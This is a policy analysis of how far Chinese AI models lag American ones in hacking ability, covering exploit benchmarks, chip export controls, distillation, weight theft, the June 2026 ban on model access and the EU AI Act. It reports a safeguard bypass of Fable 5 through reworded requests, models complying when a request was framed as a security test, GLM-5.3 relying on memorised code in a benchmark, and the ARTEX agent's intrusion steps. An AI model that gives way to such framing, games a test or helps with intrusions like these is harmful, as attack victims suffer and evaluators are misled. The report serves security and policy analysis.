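On exploit development, K3 still trailed models from April. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 lists GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. K3 was more than three months behind by this measure, though the published scores don't show how much more. It was much closer on general benchmarks. Clark notes that it typically matched or trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but he suspects that Moonshot tuned it for those benchmarks.

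Which measure matters depends on which attacks defenders are worried about. A criminal who attacks thousands of poorly defended companies can fail nine times out of ten and still break into hundreds, so the date of a model's first success is a sensible warning. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once it had initial access. Someone trying to break into an up-to-date browser needs a working exploit, and K3 could not produce one in these tests.

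### CAISI's scale and the American safeguards

CAISI also combines results from several tests into one score. Its method is based on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability at the same time. This lets CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests. CAISI then plots the scores by release date, with a trend line for the leading American models, to show roughly when American models reached a given level.

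On this scale, a model that scores 400 points more than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400), so 200 points roughly triples them. The Decoder mistakenly describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of success, which is impossible when the weaker model already succeeds more than 10% of the time.

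K3's combined score has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based on only one test, ExploitBench. Any estimate from the chart of how many months K3 lags behind would be just as uncertain.

CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests and answers, and the public versions have them on. Because the filters weren't hiding part of the models' ability, the scores compare what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can do with them. According to The Decoder, the abilities that appeared without the filters are nearly impossible to reach through the public versions.

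The Chinese models had no comparable obstacle. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the range. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. For an ordinary criminal in July 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models was therefore much smaller than the difference between 76% and 32%, and for some tasks the Chinese model may have been the better tool. The capability lag is still the right measure of how long defenders have to prepare, but a model that trails by four months can be dangerous in the meantime.

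### Whether any Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview

In tests by Anthropic, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August but said it was so good at hacking that it would withhold the weights for two more weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, claims more than twice GLM-5.2's performance on exploitation benchmarks.

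Anthropic published its tests on 29 September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from another test, GLM-5.3 hijacked the target program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 did not do so in any.

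These results matter because exploit building was where Mythos Preview stood out. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls its ability there a step change and one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to the model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that open weights are a cyber risk, so it had some reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is. But CAISI made a similar estimate, calling GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking and putting it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, the month Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

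The gap is harder to judge for longer attacks. Irregular, an AI security firm, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route into a network and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In separate assessments, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, though the tests were not identical. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. This suggests that Chinese models may still be further behind in long attacks than in building exploits. Mythos Preview had also completed AISI's "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten runs, and GLM-5.3's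 exploit scores don't show that it could do the same.

In a separate exercise, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what has changed, which is less impressive than finding an unknown flaw. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes Chinese models look closer to the leaders than they are.

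GLM-5.3 has also done well on flaws that it could not have memorised. Researchers at Anthropic used the model to find several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Cade Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in real organisations' networks. Tenzai's own expertise presumably helped, so the win doesn't show how far behind the models are, but it does show that they are useful on real systems.

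There seem to be no comparable public tests of other recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and DeepSeek V4.1. On present evidence, GLM-5.3 is the only Chinese model with a good claim to match Mythos Preview, and only at building exploits. The leading American models already averaged 76% on ExploitBench in July, well above the 57% that CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expects his company to have an open model that rivals Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Fable 5 came out in June, so he is predicting a lag of no more than about seven months.

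### The preparation window

The lag limits how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose an American developer has a dangerous model ready on day 0 and the government reviews it for 30 days before release. With a lag of four to seven months, a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model between day 120 and day 210.

- **Defenders with access from day 0** have 120 to 210 days to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the foreign model.
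- **Everyone else** gets the American model on day 30, which leaves 90 to 180 days.

The review therefore leaves the public 30 fewer days to prepare but gives some defenders a head start. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who those defenders are. A software maintainer who fixes a browser flaw during the review protects everyone who installs the update, whereas a bank that repairs only its own systems protects itself and its customers.

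Under the June executive order, a bank or software company among the trusted partners would start only after the review, around day 30, unless the developer or the government shared findings sooner. If the partners had exclusive access to the model for another 30 days, the public would get it on day 60 and have 60 to 150 days left, down from 120 to 210.

Mythos Preview is a real example, and GLM-5.3 is its approximate equivalent. Anthropic's partners learned of Mythos Preview by 7 April. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks put their release at about 28 August, so the partners had 143 days, including the 14 added by the delay. Everyone else heard the warning in April but could not use Mythos Preview to search their own software.

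The calculation assumes that the American review doesn't delay the foreign model. This is reasonable if the foreign developer works independently. But if it needs access to the American model to catch up, for instance to train on its outputs, a 30-day review could delay the foreign release by as much as 30 days. With the full 30-day delay, defenders with access from day 0 would have 150 to 240 days and everyone else 120 to 210, so the review would not reduce the public's preparation time.

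## How developers abroad catch up

A developer in Beijing that wants to match an American model needs computing power, good training data and the knowledge to use both. It can buy or rent chips, build on methods and models that others have published, train on another model's answers (distillation), or steal the model. Kyle Chan of Brookings, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects American limits on computing to hurt pretraining most, because this stage, which builds a model's basic abilities, takes a great deal of computing power. He expects American measures against distillation to have an earlier effect by slowing post-training, which refines how the model performs particular tasks.

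### Chips and rented computing

China makes its own AI chips, notably Huawei's Ascend processors, but the industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on this, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Meanwhile, Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips.

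The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 to China since 2022, but in January 2026 it relaxed its rules for some advanced chips, such as the H200. Officials now consider applications to export those chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. One condition is that applicants must list any remote users who are in China or have a parent company there, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register.

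A Chinese company could avoid import restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad. Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report. Quartz (2026) reports uncertainty over whether Chinese companies had also bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed that the licence requirement covers any company whose ultimate parent is in China (BIS, 2026). In July, White House science director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of accessing banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

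A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 directly addresses renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the power of 750 H100s. The rule covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

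The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would take a little over two years to complete a training run that large. A developer that stayed under the threshold therefore could not pretrain a flagship model in a reasonable time, but it could still do plenty of post-training.

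A developer abroad could also rent from several data centres at once. BIS adds up the computing power of sites that share workloads, so splitting one training run between them would not avoid the limit, but separate jobs at unconnected sites might each stay under it. Enforcement also depends on data centres knowing who ultimately owns their customers, and investigations are slow. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024 over possible export violations, but Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that they moved to put the company on the Entity List only in November 2026.

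Even so, the rule seems to be having an effect. The Business Times' source said Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The source thinks Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. Another source said the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027. These are anonymous forecasts made within days of the rule taking effect. Chan also expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to such controls.

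### Falling compute needs

Export controls can limit a developer's computing power but not how efficiently the developer uses it. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, which, if true, is a gain that export controls could not reverse.

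A simple formula shows how long a follower would have to wait for such improvements to make up for a shortage of chips. Let *R* be the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. After *t* years, the requirement has fallen by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. The follower catches up when that factor equals *R*, so

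*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

A rough estimate for a leading American model is 5 × 10^26 operations, 25 times the estimate for the largest Chinese models. Nobody knows *g* precisely, so the table uses a low, a middle and a very high value. The last column gives the compute advantage that would produce the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Time to catch up if *R* = 25 | *R* that would give a lag of 4–7 months |
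|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 years | 1.4–1.9 |
| 6 | 1.8 years | 1.8–2.8 |
| 60 | 0.8 years | 3.9–11 |

For a 25-fold disadvantage, the formula predicts a lag of more than nine months even at *g* = 60. A lag of four to seven months would require a *g* between 250 and 15,600, which is hard to believe. Either the inputs are wrong or followers have help that the formula does not include.

The error may lie in the compute estimates. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not publish their training compute, so the figure of 5 × 10^26 could easily be several times too high or too low. The figure may also be for the wrong model. AISI's four-month lag comes from comparing GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic may have used much less compute for Opus 4.6 than for its largest models. If *g* is 6, Anthropic would have needed less than twice Z.ai's compute to produce that lag.

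The tests may also overstate followers' capabilities, as GLM-5.2's longer lag on AISI's simulated attack suggests. If the true lag were twice as long, or eight to 14 months, a *g* between 16 and 125 would explain it. That is still fast, but the range includes the table's highest value.

Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's strength. ChinaTalk points out that developers short of chips often build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each task. These models need less compute to train than their size suggests, so a count of operations understates their strength. The formula also holds the follower's compute fixed. If that compute doubled every year, the wait at *g* = 6 would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 years.

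Wrong estimates and generous tests could together account for much of the discrepancy. But *g* is also probably higher for a follower than for a leader, because a follower can read about what works or learn from the leader's model instead of having to discover it.

### Published research and open weights

Researchers publish many of the methods that make training cheaper, and Chinese companies have been especially open with theirs. The Chinese model Kimi K3 uses an unusual form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other. An industry researcher quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* credits the model with "genuine algorithmic innovations". A developer in Seoul or Paris can study the published design and use its ideas.

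Open weights save even more work, because a developer can download a finished model and skip pretraining. This matters most outside the United States and China, which together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A French company that couldn't afford to pretrain a model like GLM-5.3 could still download it and train it further on hacking tasks. The company would start at the level of the best open model, which is some months behind the leading models.

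The US government has largely chosen not to restrict this route. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration supports open-weight models even as it accuses Chinese companies of stealing American technology. It could restrict what American developers publish, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and are already on computers around the world.

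### Distillation

Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a large number of a stronger model's answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, as when developers make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that collect answers from someone else's model in violation of its terms of service, often through fake accounts.

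American developers say distillation happens on a very large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. In June, it told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. By September, it was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns. The increase could reflect more distillation or better detection, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved anyone's model.

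The allegation about Kimi K3 is the most disputed. Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, mocked the implied timeline, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days.

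Xia's dates leave out Fable's first release on 9 June, when it was available for three days. Counting from that release, the interval is about five weeks, which is still far too short to pretrain a model of K3's size. It could be long enough for some post-training, where distillation helps most. The timing also doesn't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had alleged in February.

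The public evidence is suggestive at best. K3 sometimes calls itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, did the same. This could mean that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but a model could also pick up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text on the internet. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) complained about the lack of evidence, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many people doubted distillation could account for a model this capable. The Chinese government called the charge baseless and added, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, also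 without giving evidence.

Better evidence came in November, after American safeguards had improved. Sources told Reuters that the improved safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work and partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5. If so, distillation had been supplying something the two companies could not easily replace. But the sources are anonymous, and both companies faced new limits on computing at about the same time. Most plausibly, distillation shortens post-training by a useful amount but does not replace the expensive pretraining before it. It would then be one reason, along with published research, that *g* is high for followers.

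Distillation also affects whether an American review before release would delay a foreign model. A developer abroad cannot distil a model that is still under review, but in the meantime it can continue pretraining and learn from the previous American model.

Developers defend against distillation mainly by restricting accounts, detecting suspicious use and warning each other. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum since April. A White House memorandum of 23 April called for more such sharing between companies and government, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. One company's defences cannot stop distillation if distillers can switch to a comparable model that is easier to reach. Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use, according to one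 of Reuters' sources.

Companies also disagree about which customers to accept. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, and export law did not stop the subsidiaries from buying access to AI models. The suppliers therefore set their own rules:

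- **Google** serves customers in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation.
- **OpenAI** restricts access in China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections. In June it suspended users connected to Alibaba over suspected distillation.
- **Anthropic** limits access in China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

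Chip rules are stricter than the rules on model access. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba needs a licence for advanced Nvidia chips because its parent is Chinese, but it could legally buy answers from a model running on the same chips in America. Extending the parent-company test to model access would close the legal gap, though a developer using fake accounts would ignore it.

### Stolen weights

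A developer that stole a model's weights would have the finished model, including everything the owner had learned in training it. It would need chips only to run the model, which takes far less computing than training it. The filters on the owner's servers would not apply to the stolen copy. If the theft went unnoticed, defenders could lose all their time to prepare without knowing it. The public accusations against Moonshot concern chips and Claude's answers, not stolen weights.

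Security is the main protection against model theft, and it depends largely on the companies. OpenAI, for example, set its own security requirements for Astra. The voluntary government framework reportedly requires a secure environment, but this protects only the models that developers submit, and only during the review. Each partner or government office that holds a copy of a model is also another place it can be stolen from.

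Criminal law can punish thieves only if the authorities can reach them, so it does not work against those whose government protects them. Export law also no longer has a specific control on model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November chip rule removed it. The removal probably matters little for theft, since a thief would not apply for an export licence, but the control would have helped officials regulate what developers willingly send abroad.

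### The June 2026 access ban

The Commerce Department had already used export controls in another way, to restrict who could use models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

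Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards by wording their requests in a certain way. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, but its older models, such as Opus 4.8, remained available.

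The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Its legal basis was uncertain. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But a foreigner who queries a model on an American server receives an answer, not the model itself. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that makes this point. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

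The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after about 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which in more than 99% of cases blocked the technique Amazon had found. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

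Anthropic's tests suggest that the order did little to limit access to hacking capabilities. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, and officials could reasonably have worried that someone would find a more serious one. But even a complete shutdown of Fable 5 would not have affected anyone using Kimi K2.7.

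The order could not affect Moonshot's own training either, and the company launched K3 on 16 July, little more than two weeks after the controls ended. At most, the order interrupted distillation of Fable 5 for 18 days, and a distiller could still have used Opus 4.8 during that time. The order also could not recover any answers already collected.

It did affect American developers and their customers. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request and waited until 9 July to release it broadly, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or contractual remedy. They advise countries without a frontier developer to keep open-weight models in case they lose access again,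 and discuss Kimi K3 as a capable example.

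## How foreign models cross borders and what market law can stop

A government that cannot give orders to a foreign developer may still have power over the people who sell, host or use the developer's models inside its borders. Market law, the rules a state applies to products on its territory, works through those people. How much market law can stop depends on how a model reaches the country, and a model can do damage there even if no one there sells, hosts or uses it.

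### Four channels

A foreign developer may run the service on its own servers, as DeepSeek does with its chatbot. European governments cannot search those servers, but they can order app stores to remove the app, make network operators block the website and forbid local businesses to pay for access. They can also threaten a fine, which matters to a developer that has staff, money or plans to do business in the country. Blocking works better on companies than on individuals, who can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN) that makes them appear to be in another country.

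A domestic cloud company may host the model instead. If the weights are open, an American provider can load Kimi K3 onto its own machines and sell access without Moonshot's involvement. A manufacturer can also build a foreign model into its products, as Siemens is doing with Alibaba's Qwen, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026). The market state has the most power in these cases because the host or manufacturer is local. Officials can require a host to add filters, verify its customers' identities and log their activity, which restores most of the safeguards of a closed model. But a customer who dislikes these conditions can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

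Once people download a model's weights, there is no service to regulate. The market state can still compel users on its territory and any local website that distributes the weights. Most businesses would obey a ban, because auditors and customers can find out what software they run. A criminal running the model on a few rented processors has already accepted the risk of prison for hacking, so a further penalty for using a forbidden model would add little deterrence.

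Finally, an attacker abroad can use the model against targets in a country that the model never enters. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky uncovered such a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The language model ran on the attackers' own command server. The software they planted on the victims' machines contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. Nobody had sold, hosted or used the model in the victims' countries, so a ban there would have applied to no one. Those governments could order their universities to improve their defences, and could try to prosecute the hackers, but both measures are outside market law.

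### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and brought it back with a better filter. Moonshot could publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but anyone with a copy of the old one could keep using it. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

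Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people who have the weights can often reverse it. Leaving hacking material out of the training data may last better, since an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skills. Leaving it out also makes the model less useful to defenders.

ARTEX, a hacking tool that lets a language model plan and carry out attacks, remained in use after its developer withdrew it. The developer, known online as Autumn-27, removed the code from GitHub on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse. One Chinese-linked espionage group first used the tool nine days later. By early November, researchers could still find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to an FBI alert described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Copies and a paid edition were also still circulating.

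Model weights are much larger than a program like ARTEX, which limits who can use them. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had found no attacks involving Kimi K3 and thought the model too expensive for hackers to run. But hardware costs are a temporary obstacle, and a small one for a foreign intelligence service.

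A market state can therefore influence an open-weight release mainly before publication, by threatening to exclude the developer from its market, whereas the developer's home state can forbid the release.

### DeepSeek and the attacks in 14 countries

Vapor Panda is the American security company CrowdStrike's name for the espionage group that took up ARTEX after its withdrawal. On 29 October, CrowdStrike reported that the group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The tool ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and telecommunications companies. Nineteen were American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen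 Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

The number of successful attacks is uncertain. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company then told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140, but this figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. Nine is the safer figure for confirmed break-ins, though the true total is probably much higher.

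ARTEX supplies the model with tools and a shared record of its discoveries. A main agent divides an intrusion into tasks and gives them to other agents, which try one route after another. A person chooses the targets and steps in at important moments. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 list of mail accounts that included authentication keys, which the organisation had probably never changed. The agents used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's email. They found settings for the organisation's VPN in one user's sent mail and used them with a key from a 2024 leak to reach the internal network.

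CrowdStrike did not name the Greek victim. An article in the newspaper Proto Thema, *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*, links the case to a breach at the foreign ministry, which the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority attributed to a known Chinese group. The details are similar, but the link is the newspaper's inference.

The Greek attack relied on old keys and a careless email, not a zero-day. The model added speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A Google researcher quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* said there was still no evidence of hacking without any human involvement. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a fairly cheap model can multiply the work of a skilled group, but weak evidence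 about what happens when a foreign model crosses a threshold like OpenAI's "Critical".

The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on attackers' ARTEX systems because they were capable enough, cheap and apparently willing to help when the user called the work a security test. Price matters a great deal at ARTEX's scale, because its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At the rates in AISI's July study, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and nearly $1,200 with Anthropic's Opus models. The actual cost would depend on the exact model and on how much text it wrote as well as read, but DeepSeek would still be much cheaper.

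Hackers also use American models. TeamT5 found that a group it calls Slime22 had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so an operator who lost access to DeepSeek could try another supplier. American safeguards would make that harder, though not impossible. Amazon reported that ARTEX users had stolen access keys to other people's AI accounts and used those accounts to look for more keys.

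It is also unclear whether Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's service or ran its own copy of the model. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that the group ran models on its own equipment to save money. If it used the service, DeepSeek could have noticed the traffic and closed the account, and Chinese officials could have told it to do so. If the group had its own copy, DeepSeek could not have stopped it from using the model. Greece and the other victims had no authority in either case.

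### The EU AI Act's reach abroad

The European Union has gone furthest in using its market to regulate foreign developers. Article 2 of its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes companies that supply a model for free in the course of business.

Under Article 2, the Act can also apply to a company abroad that uses an AI system if the output "is used in the Union". Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that the clause is mainly meant to stop companies from evading the Act by sending their AI work to a foreign office and importing the results. Read very literally, it might even cover an attack command that a model in China writes and a server in Athens executes. But product regulation is unlikely to deter a spy who already ignores Greek criminal law.

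A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. Under Article 54, this person or company keeps the technical documents and answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission can fine the developer but not the representative, so the arrangement gives officials a contact in the EU but little means of collecting a fine.

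Open-source developers are exempt from appointing a representative and from supplying some of the usual documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the Commission's guidance, summarised in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents, even if they give the weights away.

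The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the Commission and can argue that the model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a less compute-intensive model on other grounds. Huxiu's article gives a different test, 70 billion parameters, which is not in the Act. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

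*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training. A model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters would therefore need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. With open weights, officials can work out *N* for themselves, but they depend on the developer for *D*.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market on the earlier date have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are too recent to benefit. The Commission can take increasingly severe steps:

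1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model itself. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers the technical access that developers must provide and the choice of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.
3. It can require the developer to correct problems.
4. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

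It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that Chinese companies were among the recipients. About ten developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety, and about 20 companies were asked about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. It is unclear which questions the Chinese companies received, so they may have been asked about copyright and training data rather than their models' cyber capabilities.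 The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, fine or market restriction against any Chinese developer.

Chinese developers have different reasons to cooperate with the EU than with the US. European companies are adopting Chinese models, partly because they are cheap. Huxiu reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek. Yet no Chinese model developer was among the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by early August. Huxiu suggests that such commitments could conflict with Chinese controls on sending advanced models abroad. The code does not cover hacking, so the lack of Chinese signatories is only a rough sign of how willing these developers are to work with European regulators.

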